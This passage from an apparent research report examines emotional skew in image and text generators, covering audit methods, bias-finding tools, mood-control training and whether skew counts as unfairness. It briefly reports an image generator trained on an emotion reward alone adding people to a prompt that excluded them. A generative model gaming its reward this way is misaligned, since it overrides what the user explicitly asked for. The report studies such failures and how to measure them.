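Models may also express different emotions depending on the language a user writes in. Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o and Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 the same tasks in English and Chinese, with 100 runs for each combination of model and language. When describing their "ideal state", the models used more words for excited, high-energy happiness in English than in Chinese. They also rated such feelings as more desirable in English. Both results match a known difference between Americans and East Asians.

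Results on other tasks did not match the human pattern. Changing the language did not reproduce the expected difference in words for calm happiness, or in the emotions shown in generated pictures of success and failure. Hu and colleagues attribute the extremely positive answers in some tasks to preference tuning, but did not test untuned versions of the models. Answers about an ideal state are also weak evidence of the tone a model would use in an ordinary email or story.

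The language of the prompt can also change who appears. Kolors, an image model from the Chinese company Kuaishou, generated women in 46% of its portraits when the prompt was in English and 0.3% when it was in Chinese, although the Chinese wording was gender-neutral. The other three Chinese models showed no such effect. None of Wei and colleagues' Chinese prompts contained emotion words, so their results don't show whether the Chinese word for "angry" shifts gender or race as the English one does.

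### Why neither audit replaces the other

Suppose two generators each make 1,000 portraits from prompts that mention neither a group nor an emotion. Half the portraits show people from group A and half from group B. In the baseline, 10% of each group look angry.

| | Generator X | Generator Y |
|---|---|---|
| Angry portraits of group A | 90 of 500 (18%) | 200 of 500 (40%) |
| Angry portraits of group B | 10 of 500 (2%) | 200 of 500 (40%) |
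| Anger overall | 10% | 40% |
| Difference from the baseline | 0 points | +30 points |
| Difference between groups | 16 points | 0 points |

An audit of the overall emotion mix would pass generator X, even though it makes people from group A look angry nine times as often as it does people from group B. A head count would also pass it, because each group appears in half of the portraits. An audit that compares emotions between the groups would flag X but pass generator Y, which makes everyone look angry four times as often as the baseline.

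The overall rate of anger, *r*, is an average of the two groups' rates, weighted by each group's share of the portraits, *w*:

$$r = w_A r_A + w_B r_B$$

The overall rate of anger doesn't show how anger is divided between groups, because many pairs of group rates give the same average. Comparing groups, however, doesn't require knowing how much anger is right. For example, the gender-swap test by Herbert and colleagues did not need correct emotion labels.

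Researchers also have to choose which proportion to measure. In generator X, 90% of the angry portraits show group A, but only 18% of group A's portraits are angry. Wei and colleagues measured proportions of the first type, which describe who appears when a user asks for anger. These do not measure how often a model makes men look angry by default, which would require prompts that name a group but no emotion.

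Naming the group in the prompt also lets researchers measure emotional bias toward people the models rarely or never draw otherwise. FairFace classified none of the faces in the 8,000 portraits made without an emotion word as Black women aged 60 or over, so those portraits can't be used to measure how often a model makes older Black women look angry. Black women under 40 made up 1.3% of the faces, compared with about 5% expected from the world population, and four of the eight models drew none.

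## Tools for detecting and correcting emotional skew

Mehta and Buntain think the first step toward reducing emotional skew is to make users aware of it. They also suggest adapting interfaces from fairness research and cite a 2022 review of fair ranking by Gourab Patro and colleagues, but they don't describe a design. Fair ranking reorders lists, such as search results or job applicants, so that each group gets a suitable share of the top few places, which get most of the attention. An image generator could similarly make more pictures than it shows and select a set with a suitable mix of emotions.

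### Re-ranking pictures by emotion

Such a tool could work as follows:

1. The user enters a prompt and chooses a mix of emotions, or accepts a default mix.
2. The generator makes 20 candidate pictures from different random noise.
3. A classifier labels the emotion that each candidate evokes.
4. The program picks the four candidates whose labels come closest to the requested mix, measured by total variation distance. It breaks ties by how well the pictures match the prompt.
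5. The interface shows the four pictures with their labels, along with the label counts for all 20, so that the user can see what the generator tends to produce.

Suppose a user asks for "an old lighthouse" and wants half the pictures to evoke contentment, a quarter awe and a quarter fear.

| Emotion | Requested | Labels of the 20 candidates | Pictures shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contentment | 50% | 4 (20%) | 2 |
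| Awe | 25% | 6 (30%) | 1 |
| Fear | 25% | 7 (35%) | 1 |
| Sadness | 0% | 2 (10%) | 0 |
| Excitement | 0% | 1 (5%) | 0 |

The distance from the requested mix is 0.30 for the 20 candidates and 0 for the four on display.

Label errors can undo most of this improvement. Suppose eight of the 20 candidates really evoke fear, and the classifier labels 60% of them as fear, along with 15% of the other twelve. It then labels about seven pictures as fear, as in the table. On average, 73% of the pictures labeled as fear are frightening, and so are 24% of the rest. If the missed ones are spread evenly among the other labels, the four displayed pictures include an average of 1.44 frightening ones, when the user asked for one. Four pictures chosen at random would include an average of 1.6, so the tool has barely helped, even though the displayed labels match the request exactly.

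Errors that depend on style could do more damage. If the classifier labels every dark picture as fear, a user who asks for no fear will see only bright pictures, even if some dark ones are peaceful. The interface could let users correct labels, and could sometimes show an unsorted set for comparison.

Re-ranking also can't reliably supply a mood that the generator rarely produces. If each candidate has a 20% chance of evoking contentment, a batch of 20 will include at least two such pictures 93% of the time. If the chance is 5%, that figure falls to 26%. Larger batches would help, but they take longer. *EmoFeedback²*, which generates eight candidates and scores each one for emotion, takes 11 seconds to generate the eight on one graphics processor. At that rate, 20 would take about 28 seconds.

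The comparison with fair ranking is limited because images aren't harmed by going unseen, unlike applicants, who may lose a job if they are ranked at the bottom of a list. The case for a particular mix of emotions therefore has to come from what users want.

### Audits and documentation

Developers can audit a model for emotional skew before releasing it. The audit would need one set of prompts that readers judge to have no mood, to measure emotion that nobody requested, and another set that names emotions, to test whether the model can still produce them. It should also include enough pictures to detect changes between versions. Even with perfect labels, auditors would need about 680 pictures from each version for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in frightening pictures from 10% to 15%.

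Sahler and Jentzsch (2025) ran a small test of this kind on text. In *Evaluating Prompt Engineering Strategies for Sentiment Control in AI-Generated Texts*, they asked gpt-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, 80 questions without mentioning emotion. A classifier labeled 55 answers neutral, 23 joyful, one angry and one fearful. Nearly all the answers to factual questions were neutral, while about half the answers to subjective ones were joyful. An audit that used only factual questions would have missed most of the joyful answers.

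For images, *Quantifying Bias in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Vice, Akhtar and colleagues, 2023) proposed three general measures of bias, which are neither limited to social groups nor specific to emotion. *Exploring Bias in over 100 Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025) applied them to public models, so audits on this scale are feasible. The 2025 study also found a trade-off between artistic style transfer and perceived bias, which suggests that auditors should compare art generators with each other as well as with general-purpose generators.

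Developers could publish the results in a model card, a short document that describes a model's intended uses and measured performance. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards in 2019. A useful entry would give specific figures, because a buyer would learn almost nothing from a claim that the model has "low emotional bias." It might read: "Raters said that 14% of pictures generated from 700 prompts with no obvious mood evoked fear, compared with 9% of photographs of the same subjects." The entry should report expressed and evoked emotion separately. It should also state how many prompts the model refused and, if software assigned the labels, how often the software was wrong.

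### Paired prompts and open-ended bias finders

An audit with a fixed list of questions can only find the biases its designers thought of. Paired prompts, which differ in a single word or concept, can be more flexible. Auditors can change a detail that shouldn't affect the mood, as Huang and colleagues did when they replaced a baker with an accountant. Auditors can also change the mood itself and see which version produces pictures most like the originals.

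Chinchure, Shukla and colleagues (2023), in *TIBET*, automated the second approach for many kinds of bias. GPT-3.5 lists ways in which a prompt's pictures might be biased, then writes variants of the prompt that each change one concept. The generator makes 48 pictures for every version. Another model answers questions about the pictures, and the program reduces its answers to a list of words and their frequencies. If *w* is a word's frequency in the original set and *w′* its frequency in a variant's set, the overlap between the two sets is

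$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\sum_i \min(w_i, w'_i)}{\sum_i \max(w_i, w'_i)}$$

The original pictures count as unbiased if they overlap equally with every variant, and as biased if they mostly resemble one. The bias score is the square root of *D*/*D*ₘₐₓ, where *D* is the average distance of the overlaps from their mean and *D*ₘₐₓ is its value when one overlap is 1 and the rest are 0.

Suppose pictures of "a kitchen" overlap by 0.3 with those of a cheerful kitchen, 0.6 with those of a gloomy one and 0.3 with those of a frightening one. Then *D* is 0.13, *D*ₘₐₓ is 0.44, and the score is 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the pictures resembled all three variants equally, the score would be 0. The method therefore assumes that an even mix is correct, which is questionable for kitchens.

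TIBET can find emotional skew, but not reliably. For the prompt "a philosopher", facial expression was one of the three strongest biases, along with culture and gender, and "serious" was among the most common words. GPT-3.5, which TIBET uses to list possible biases for each prompt, listed emotion for "Sailor on a sinking ship", where the prompt already implies a mood, but not for "a person walking on a beach", where an unrequested mood would be more informative. In a test, GPT-3.5 listed 87% of the common societal biases that human judges considered relevant, but only 54% of all relevant biases.

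The tool's standard emotion question is also only about "the person in the image", so it measures expressed emotion and makes no sense for images without people, such as one of an empty corridor.

Chinchure and colleagues simulated errors in the answers and found that when 18% were wrong, the bias scores changed by about 13%. But they assumed that errors on one image were independent of errors on the others. A model that consistently mistakes dark lighting for fear would distort the scores more, because its errors would not average out.

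OpenBias, which Moreno D'Incà and colleagues introduced in 2024, searches for biases in image generators, starting from a collection of captions. The survey *Trustworthy Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) describes the steps in this kind of search. A language model proposes possible biases for each caption, with a question and a set of answers for each bias. The generator draws several pictures from the caption, and another model answers the questions about them. An uneven spread of answers indicates a bias.

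OpenBias can include a question about mood, but only if its language model generates one. *MineTheGap* (2025) ran OpenBias on 200 prompts and got only 19 distinct kinds of bias. For "A lioness walking in tall grass", the suggestions included the animal, its color and the height of the grass, although such a picture could easily be either majestic or menacing. OpenBias also discards suggestions about anything the caption already specifies, which would be useful for emotion because a gloomy picture of "a gloomy forest" is not skewed.

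In a benchmark from *AutoDebias* (2025), OpenBias detected biases with 31% accuracy, compared with 92% for the paper's own detector. OpenBias was not designed for fine visual details such as spiky hair. A simple way to check for emotional bias would be to ask about both expressed and evoked emotion for every set of pictures, instead of relying on the language model's suggestions.

### Asking for a different mood

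A user who notices an unwanted mood in a model's output can ask for a different one. This works fairly well for text. Sahler and Jentzsch had gpt-3.5-turbo answer the same 80 questions in each of Ekman's six emotions, and scored the answers with F1. One prompt, for example, asked it to name the capital of France while expressing disgust.

| Method | Emotion score |
|---|---|
| Instruction plus six examples written by a person | 0.785 |
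| Further training on 96 human-written examples | 0.743 |
| Plain instruction | 0.738 |
| Instruction plus six examples written by a language model | 0.605 |
| Instruction to explain how the answer conveys the emotion | 0.533 |

Further training was no better than a plain instruction, and it reduced accuracy on the factual questions to 90%, compared with about 98% for the best prompts. The prompt with human-written examples may owe its lead partly to luck, because another prompt with the same number of human-written examples, by a different author and in a different order, scored only 0.645.

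*EPIG* compared several ways of adding emotion to ten neutral prompts for image generation. Adding a single word such as "joyful" reduced the error in valence from 0.356 to 0.292, on a scale from 0 to 1, but left the error in arousal at 0.465. Having a language model expand the prompt gave similar results. EPIG's own method describes the subject with the three words closest to the target emotion in an emotion dictionary, as in "a withdrawn, dejected, sorrowful child in a room". This lowered the arousal error to 0.402, with a valence error of 0.308.

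These differences are weak evidence, because images that always scored 0.5 would have an average error of 0.26 on both measures, which is lower than the error of any of the methods. The CLIP-based scale may be poorly calibrated. The failures are easier to interpret. Asking for anxiety made an image of a beach look more intense but not clearly anxious, and emotion words sometimes had no visible effect on an image of a cat.

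Prompting has limits as a way to correct emotional skew. In human ratings from the *EmoGenie* test, even GPT-Image-2 usually failed to evoke anger on request. Prompting also helps only users who notice the skew and know how to describe what they want instead.

### Building mood controls into the generator

Designers can instead let users set valence and arousal directly. EmotiCrafter, which Shengqi Dang and colleagues introduced in 2025, adds a network trained on pairs of neutral and emotional prompts. The network takes a neutral prompt and values for valence and arousal, then changes the image generator's internal representation of the prompt to resemble that of the emotional version. The training doesn't measure the mood of the finished pictures.

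Controlling an image's emotion often changes its content as well. *Balancing Emotional Alignment and Semantic Consistency in Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning* shows images EmotiCrafter generated from a prompt about a boy reading a comic book under a tree. At some settings, the tree disappeared or the comic book became a smartphone. At the highest valence and arousal, the main subject was a cat instead of the boy.

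*EmoFeedback²* checks the finished picture. It trains a multimodal model to estimate valence and arousal, then uses reinforcement learning to reward an image generator for pictures close to the target values. After training, the multimodal model can also compare the best and worst of eight pictures and rewrite the prompt for another round. The table shows the average errors on a scale from 1 to 9.

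| Version | Valence error | Arousal error |
|---|---|---|
| Neither training nor rewriting | 1.118 | 1.356 |
| Rewriting only | 0.683 | 0.904 |
| Training only | 0.622 | 0.861 |
| Both | 0.510 | 0.767 |

Rewriting alone produced most of the improvement, with no change to the generator. In a separate test, 20 people rated pictures without knowing the targets. Based on their ratings, the errors were 0.62 for valence and 0.72 for arousal, compared with 0.93 and 0.90 for Qwen-Image, the best of the other generators. These ratings are stronger evidence than the automatic scores because the raters had no part in the training.

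Rewarding emotion alone gives the generator an incentive to change the scene. For a tranquil lake with "no people", one version trained this way added a person and a boat when the target was very happy and excited. The September 2026 method in *Balancing Emotional Alignment and Semantic Consistency in Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning* discourages such changes with a neutral anchor. For each picture with a requested mood, the generator makes another from the same prompt and the same initial noise, with valence and arousal set to zero. Training then minimizes

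$$L = -J + \lambda\,\lVert f(x_{\text{mood}}) - f(x_{\text{neutral}})\rVert^2$$

Here *J* is the reinforcement learning objective, which favors pictures close to the requested valence and arousal. The function *f* uses CLIP to turn a picture into a list of numbers that represents its broad content. The second term grows as the two pictures become less alike, and λ sets its weight. Comparing CLIP's numbers rather than individual pixels leaves the generator free to change color and lighting.

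The researchers tested 132 prompts at 25 combinations of valence and arousal, on scales from −3 to 3.

| Method and generator | Valence error | Arousal error | Match to prompt | Image quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EmotiCrafter, SDXL | 1.51 | 1.83 | 27.7 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4 rewrites the prompt, SDXL | 1.52 | 1.86 | 31.2 | 0.91 |
| GPT-4 rewrites the prompt, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 1.62 | 1.83 | 31.2 | 0.89 |
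| Emotion reward only, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 1.10 | 1.38 | 28.6 | 0.82 |
| Reward and anchor, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 1.13 | 1.49 | 30.2 | 0.86 |

The anchor restored much of the match to the prompt but slightly reduced emotional accuracy. The full method still matched prompts less closely than GPT-4's rewriting, which required no training. It also produced lower-quality images than EmotiCrafter.

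All of these methods have large errors. If the five settings on each scale are evenly spaced, a method whose pictures always scored zero would have an average error of 1.8. Compared with that baseline, EmotiCrafter had no useful control over arousal, and the new method had only modest control. The choice of generator also mattered, because when the researchers trained SDXL with the same reward and anchor, its errors were almost the same as EmotiCrafter's.

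The predictor that measured these errors also supplied the reward, so the scores may overstate how well the trained versions perform. A study with 30 volunteers provides some independent support. On five-point scales, they rated the full method 4.32 for conveying the emotion, against 3.67 for EmotiCrafter, and 4.45 for matching the prompt, against 2.72. However, they saw the target emotion before rating each picture, which could have influenced their ratings.

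The anchor is neutral only in that nobody requested a mood for it. If the generator makes kitchens gloomy by default, the anchor will be gloomy too, and CLIP's numbers may reflect some of that gloom as well as the content. Designers who want to correct a skewed default should therefore have people rate the anchor pictures first.

### Who would choose the target

Fairness tuning needs a target for a whole set of pictures, rather than for each picture as mood controls do. Fair Diffusion, a 2023 method from Felix Friedrich and colleagues, steers some pictures toward one group and some toward another, at rates the user sets. Xudong Shen and colleagues (2024) instead trained the generator to bring the mix of groups it draws closer to a chosen distribution. They balanced gender and race, but chose a mix of 75% young and 25% old people for age. *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models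 through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025) describes a method that rewrites prompts to include underrepresented groups more often.

All three methods could work for emotion, but the target has to depend on the prompt. An even split across Mikels's eight categories would mean that half of all kitchen images evoke a negative emotion, and one in eight evoke disgust. A single target for all prompts together would be no better, because a generator could meet it while matching emotions to the wrong prompts, such as fear to kitchens and amusement to funerals.

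Users can choose it for their own projects, but when people type "a kitchen" and express no preference, the developer must decide.

The developer could set only an upper limit on a particular emotion instead of specifying a complete mix of emotions. For example, it could require that no more than 10% of pictures from prompts with no obvious mood evoke fear. This is easier to defend than an exact share for awe, and it leaves room for variety. Someone still has to choose the 10%, so the developer should publish the limit and let users turn it off.

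### How corrections can introduce new problems

Correcting a generator with a skewed classifier can introduce a new skew. Suppose the classifier consistently rates pictures one point less pleasant than people do, on the scale from −3 to 3. A generator trained until its pictures score 0 will make pictures that people rate +1, and the same classifier will not detect this error.

Some emotional editing tools depend heavily on a classifier. *Make Me Happier* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduces EmoEditor, which changes a picture to evoke a chosen emotion. A classifier trained on EmoSet, with 73% accuracy, labeled more than 330,000 pairs of training pictures. When someone uses the system, the same classifier checks each edit, and the system tries again, up to 30 times, until the label matches the chosen emotion and the picture is still similar enough to the original. Repeated attempts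 give the system more chances to produce a picture that gets the right label but doesn't evoke that emotion in a person.

Mehta and Buntain's classifier would also be a poor guide for training. Without a neutral label, it could never reward a picture for evoking no particular emotion, and it would often fail to reward one that evoked anger. The researchers call for a new dataset in which people rate every image from 0 to 10 on each emotion. A classifier trained on it could recognize pictures that evoke little emotion or several emotions at once.

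Before using a scorer for training, developers should check its average error as well as its correlation with human ratings. A scorer that is always one point too low can still have a perfect correlation. The concordance coefficient also penalizes a constant shift. *MooD* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports both coefficients for a dataset of 63,387 pictures that a multimodal model labeled for valence and arousal. On a small sample that people had also rated, the correlation for valence was 0.914 and the concordance was 0.913. Because these figures are so close, any overall shift must be small, although the model could still misjudge one style, such as dark paintings.

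A correction can aim for the wrong emotion even if its scorer is accurate. A generator that made cheerful images by default would hinder people illustrating a war memorial, a crime novel or an article about grief. Some could get what they wanted by asking for a darker mood, but only if the generator could still produce one after the correction. Tuning for visual appeal seems to have weakened that ability in DanceFlux.

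Developers should test requests for dark pictures before and after any correction. Suppose a correction reduces the false-positive rate for fear from 0.4 to 0.1 and the true-positive rate from 0.6 to 0.3. Sensitivity, *d′*, rises from 0.51 to 0.76, even though a horror illustrator who asks for a frightening picture now gets one half as often.

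## Should emotion count as a dimension of fairness?

Mehta and Buntain call for research on bias to include emotion, which raises the question of whether a mood can be unfair. In 2020, Su Lin Blodgett and colleagues reviewed 146 papers on "bias" in language technology and found that the papers' reasons for concern were often vague. They asked researchers to explain which system behaviors are harmful, in what ways, to whom and why. If a generator makes every kitchen gloomy, the hardest of these questions to answer is who is harmed.

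### Reasons to include emotion

Generated pictures reach many people who never wrote a prompt. Mehta and Buntain warn that popular models could push both users and their audiences toward negative emotions. The evidence on emotional contagion suggests that any one picture has a tiny effect, but the audience is very large. If generated pictures got a billion views a month, and 5% of those views involved fear that nobody had asked for, that would be 50 million such views a month.

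This is a good reason to measure emotional skew, but it doesn't make the skew unfair, because fairness depends on how harm is distributed rather than how much there is. Smog over a whole city is a serious health problem even if everyone breathes the same air. It is also a fairness problem if the air is worse in poor districts.

A second argument identifies a group that the same image may harm more than it harms other viewers. Mehta and Buntain point to rising anxiety disorders in the United States, especially among young people, and suggest that the harms may fall particularly on young women. They did not test whether anxious or young people react more strongly to generated images, and a rise in anxiety doesn't establish that they do.

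The third argument is practical. Fairness research already has audits, metrics and experienced auditors, so adding emotion to existing audits would take less work than building new ones. Mehta and Buntain cite work by Deborah Raji and colleagues on an "accountability gap", in which nobody properly evaluates a system until it is in use and may already have hurt people. However, auditors can use fairness methods to study emotion without calling emotional bias unfair, just as they can test a model for privacy leaks without calling a leak unfair.

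The label could also divert money from more serious problems. In *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI*, Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari (2025) advise researchers to prioritize harms by how common and severe they are and how they are distributed. For a medical system, they would put biases that could cause misdiagnosis in underserved communities ahead of differences in the style of its answers.

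Fairness researchers already measure emotion. The metrics that Truong and colleagues examine include Huang and colleagues' sentiment test and Psycholinguistic Norms, which scores text for valence, arousal, dominance and five emotions. Researchers use Psycholinguistic Norms to compare how a model writes about people of different races, genders, religions and occupations. Both metrics treat emotion as the outcome and compare it across groups of people.

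Mehta and Buntain put emotions in the place of groups. The statistics still work, but unequal rates between groups are unfair because they wrong people, as when a lender rejects too many qualified women. Joy can't be wronged by a generator that draws too little of it. To show unfairness, researchers still have to identify people whom the skew harms.

### Reasons to leave it out

The main argument against including emotion is that fairness compares how people or groups are treated. Truong and colleagues define unfair outcomes as unequal treatment based on traits tied to social groups and irrelevant to the task. If every user gets outputs with the same excess of fear, no user is treated worse than another.

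One reply is that equal treatment can impose unequal burdens, as when a building has only stairs. Another is that some injustice doesn't depend on comparison. A court that convicts every defendant treats them all alike but still wrongs the innocent ones.

The court example works because innocent people are owed an acquittal, and it is much less clear that anyone is owed a particular mix of emotions. There is no correct target distribution, so a user can hardly claim a right to 30% contentment. People could still have weaker claims that don't depend on a correct overall mix. Someone who asks for a picture of grief can reasonably expect the generator to attempt it, and someone who writes in Polish can expect as good a service as someone who writes in English.

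Critics can also accept that emotional skew is a fault but call it something other than unfairness. Guo and colleagues describe the suppression of negative emotion as a loss of user autonomy, because a general preference overrides what the user asked for. They also warn of "reversed alignment", in which users adapt to the taste built into the model. "Poor instruction-following" describes a generator that draws a smile when the prompt says "sad" well enough. The term is less useful when the prompt doesn't specify a mood, and it doesn't cover the effect on people who see the picture but didn't write the prompt.

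Manipulation is another candidate. Klenk discusses it separately from bias and fairness, which makes sense because a manipulator can treat everyone equally. The word fits when a developer keeps a model's skew toward fear because alarmed people scroll longer, but it fits poorly when nobody intended the skew or knew about it.

Some philosophers object to emotional influence by machines more generally. University of Leeds' *Conversational AI's empathetic responses are 'deeply morally problematic', AHC philosopher argues* reports that Alba Curry and Amanda Cercas Curry oppose emotional regulation by chatbots, a feature developers often add to keep users engaged. Their objection would apply even to a chatbot that comforted every user equally well. But a developer who removed all deliberate empathy would still have to choose a tone, because a flat reply to bad news also affects the user.

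If a skew affects everyone equally and there is evidence that it makes people feel worse, "harm to well-being" is probably the most accurate name for it. The name is less suitable when the harm comes from a stereotype, because a viewer may enjoy a picture that demeans somebody else. More than one of these names can apply to the same skew, so a skew that is manipulation or poor instruction-following can also be unfair.

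### A three-part test

To decide whether a difference is unfair, Truong and colleagues ask what the harm or benefit is, which traits should make no difference to it, and which factors could justify a difference. They call the traits morally arbitrary and the justifying factors morally decisive. Their condition comes from work on equality of opportunity in political philosophy. If *b* is the harm or benefit that a person gets from system *h*, *s* and *s′* are two sets of arbitrary traits, and *d* stands for the decisive factors, then a fair system satisfies

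$$F^h(b \mid s, d) = F^h(b \mid s', d)$$

where *F* is the distribution of *b*. In words, people who are alike in every way that matters must have the same chances of harm and benefit, whatever their other traits. Equalized odds has a similar structure, with the applicant's ability to repay as the decisive factor.

Researchers often skip the last part of the test. According to Truong and colleagues, neither the sentiment test nor Psycholinguistic Norms accounts for decisive factors, which could justify a difference in emotion, so both treat every difference as suspect. But a story about a janitor's day might be gloomier than one about an office worker's because the janitor has worse pay and hours.

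The table applies the test to three invented cases.

| Case | Possible harm | Who bears it | What could justify a difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every user gets more fear | Distress, or pictures that don't suit their purpose | All users and viewers | Nothing to justify if the effects are equal |
| One depicted group gets more anger | A hostile stereotype | Members of that group, including those who never use the generator | The scene that the user requested |
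| Speakers of one language get gloomier outputs | A worse service | People who write in that language | The topic, or what those speakers consider a fitting tone |

### More fear for everyone

Suppose 14 of every 100 pictures each user receives are frightening, compared with 9 in the baseline. If the harm is the number of frightening pictures, all users are harmed equally, so the skew is not unfair.

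The result changes if the harm is distress. Suppose that one frightening picture in ten distresses people with an anxiety disorder, but only one in a hundred distresses other people:

| | Distressing pictures per 100, baseline | Distressing pictures per 100, with the skew |
|---|---|---|
| People with an anxiety disorder | 0.90 | 1.40 |
| Other people | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Gap | 0.81 | 1.26 |

The skew widens the gap, but the gap would exist without it. Removing the gap completely would require a generator that never frightened anyone, which would be useless for horror. Truong and colleagues therefore want researchers to set a threshold for when a harm is serious enough to matter, based on how people use the system. They suggest that offensive content in 1% of replies might be acceptable from a general chatbot but not from one that provides mental health support. Researchers could set a threshold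 for excess fear in the same way.

A skew that affects all viewers equally could also harm people who never see the pictures. In *Fear and Affective Injustice*, Archer and Mills describe experiments in which participants who looked at frightening images, such as snakes or a gun pointed at the camera, reported less empathy than a control group toward members of other social groups, but not toward members of their own. If generated pictures had the same effect, minorities could suffer most of the harm from a skew that all viewers shared. But the effect may not carry over, because a gun pointed at the viewer is far more alarming than a gloomy kitchen.

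The first case is therefore a fairness problem only if researchers can identify a group that suffers more from the skew and the difference is large enough to matter.

### More anger for one group

The second case is the clearest example of unfairness, because the arbitrary trait belongs to the person in the picture and the harm can reach everyone who shares that trait. Image models may well be unfair in this way, since Wei and colleagues found that these models associate anger with some kinds of people more than others.

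Research on films gives an idea of the harm. Archer and Mills cite a survey in which the British charity Changing Faces questioned people with scars, birthmarks and other visible differences. Respondents were more than twice as likely to have seen someone with a visible difference play a villain as a romantic lead. About a third reported low confidence, problems with body image and low self-esteem as long-term effects of negative portrayals. Such reports can't establish how much harm the films caused, but they show who may be harmed and how.

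The severity of an emotional bias also depends on the group. Myisha Cherry argues in a 2023 paper, summarized on PhilPeople, that the "Angry Black Woman" stereotype can cause people to underperform at emotional, social and political tasks. A generator that made older White men look angry would fail the same formal test, but it would probably do less damage because it would not reinforce a stereotype with a similar history.

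The scene can justify a difference in emotion between groups. Suppose people look angry in 60% of protest pictures and 5% of office pictures, whichever group they belong to. If half the prompts about group A and a tenth of those about group B ask for protests, and the rest ask for offices, then 32.5% of group A's pictures show anger, compared with 10.5% of group B's. The gap disappears when auditors compare pictures of the same scene.

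This defense works only if users asked for those scenes. If users typed only "a person from group A" and the generator kept choosing protests, the choice of scene would be part of the stereotype. Auditors should therefore adjust for what the prompt says, not for what the generator adds. Developers also shouldn't fix the problem by making everyone smile, because cheerful faces throughout a civil rights march would misrepresent the marchers in a different way.

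### Gloomier outputs in one language

In the third case, the users themselves lose out. Their language is usually an arbitrary trait, since a person who asks for a bedtime story in Lithuanian has the same need as one who asks in English. Truong and colleagues accept that language skills may affect access to some language-specific services, but not to essential functions. A gloomy tone would therefore be a more serious problem in health advice than in a joke generator.

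Auditors should compare the outputs in each language with what its speakers consider fitting, rather than aim for equal scores across languages, because cultures differ in which emotions they value. Americans and East Asians, for example, differ in how much they value excited happiness. Suppose the average positivity score is 0.60 in English and 0.45 in another language. If speakers of each language consider their average about right, neither group gets worse service. But if speakers of the second language would prefer 0.55, their outputs are 0.10 less positive than they want, while English speakers get what they want. That difference would be unfair even if it were unintentional, such as when it results from a shortage of training text other than news.

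The sentiment scores must also be comparable. A classifier trained mostly on English could mistake ordinary politeness in another language for coldness, so auditors would need native speakers to check its labels.

### Wronging people through their emotions

A recent branch of philosophy offers a different argument for taking emotional skew seriously. In *Anger, Affective Injustice and Emotion Regulation*, Archer and Mills define affective injustice broadly as injustice that people face specifically as beings with emotions. They build on a 2018 paper by Amia Srinivasan, which discusses the 1965 Cambridge debate between James Baldwin and William F. Buckley Jr. Buckley did not deny the history of racial oppression that Baldwin described, but argued that continued Black anger would provoke white violence.

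Srinivasan argues that anger can be fitting even when it is unhelpful. It is fitting if it responds to a real moral violation, has a proper motive and is proportionate to the wrong. Victims of oppression often have to choose between fitting anger and the calm that would improve their situation. Srinivasan considers having to make this choice a further injustice.

AI rewriting tools could affect this choice. Language models tend to make people's emails more formal and empathetic, and a tenant complaining about a discriminatory landlord may get better results from a softened letter. But if the tool softens it without being asked, the tenant may not notice there was a choice.

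Stockdale (2024), in *(Why) Do We Need a Theory of Affective Injustice?*, doubts that having to choose between a fitting emotion and a useful one is unjust in itself, since people often face that choice, for example when an offensive joke is funny but laughing would be unwise. Stockdale argues that affective injustice lies in the norms, practices and relationships of an unjust society, and concludes that even very privileged people live with it. On this view, an emotional skew that affected everyone could be part of an injustice, but critics would have to connect it to unjust social conditions.

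Gallegos (2021), in *Affective injustice and fundamental affective goods*, gives a more general account, in which affective injustice occurs when people lack emotional goods they are owed. Gallegos suggests two fundamental goods: subjective well-being, and emotional aptness, meaning that a person's emotions fit what they respond to. This gives a reason to worry about emotional skew in either direction, because too much fear could reduce well-being and relentless cheerfulness could make emotions less apt. Gallegos illustrates the loss of aptness with soma, the drug in *Brave New World* that keeps people happy but unable to feel anger or fear when they should.

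The difficulty is deciding how much deprivation amounts to an injustice. Gallegos counts undue exposure to frequent or intense fear, and life in depressing surroundings, but warns against counting every slight loss of well-being. Archer and Mills describe people living in fear, including victims of domestic abuse and workers threatened with retaliation. An occasional gloomy picture is far less serious. An emotional skew in nearly everything a person saw or read would be a better candidate for an injustice, especially if the person couldn't avoid it.

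*An ecological approach to affective injustice* argues that built environments can deprive people of well-being, either deliberately or by accident, and uses hostile architecture as an example. Generated media could likewise become part of people's surroundings and cause emotional harm that nobody intended.

Lopez‐Cantero's overview of this research, *Affective Injustice*, defines affective injustice as unjust interference with people's emotional lives, which is broad enough to include generative AI. Philosophers have begun to apply the idea to AI. *Don't go reading my emotions* (2025) examines emotion-recognition programs and warns that they could alienate people from their own feelings. No published work appears to apply the idea to emotional skew in generated images or text, so this report extends the theory by applying it to rewriting tools and gloomy pictures.

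### Whose idea of neutral

*Don't go reading my emotions* also warns of emotional imperialism, in which a dominant group imposes its emotional norms on a marginalized group and treats that group's own norms as deviant and inferior. Archer and Mills give the example of pressure on public figures in Britain to wear a poppy in admiration of the armed forces.

Audits of emotional skew could similarly impose norms, because somebody has to decide what counts as neutral. If raters from one country regard a slight smile as neutral, they may score a reserved portrait from another country as cold. A developer who corrected this "bias" would then add unwarranted smiles to such portraits. Truong and colleagues note that many fairness benchmarks apply American norms even though they are meant for English speakers around the world.

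The people who rate images for preference tuning are also a narrow group. Guo and colleagues report that 89% of the annotators for the reward model HPSv3 were between 18 and 40. They found that earlier safety research had labeled some images as "self-harm" or "violence" only for showing negative emotion. A filter based on such labels could block pictures of mourning.

Language models may have emotional norms that their answers don't reveal. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026) write in *Feeling Rules in Language Models* that a model may validate a user's anger when asked directly but still implicitly judge it inappropriate. USC Viterbi's *Not Feeling It* (2024) describes research by Zihao He and colleagues on "affective alignment", or how closely a model's emotional tone matches that of humans in similar contexts. Even a model with a close match may match some people better than others, so an auditor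 who reports one should say which humans the model matched.

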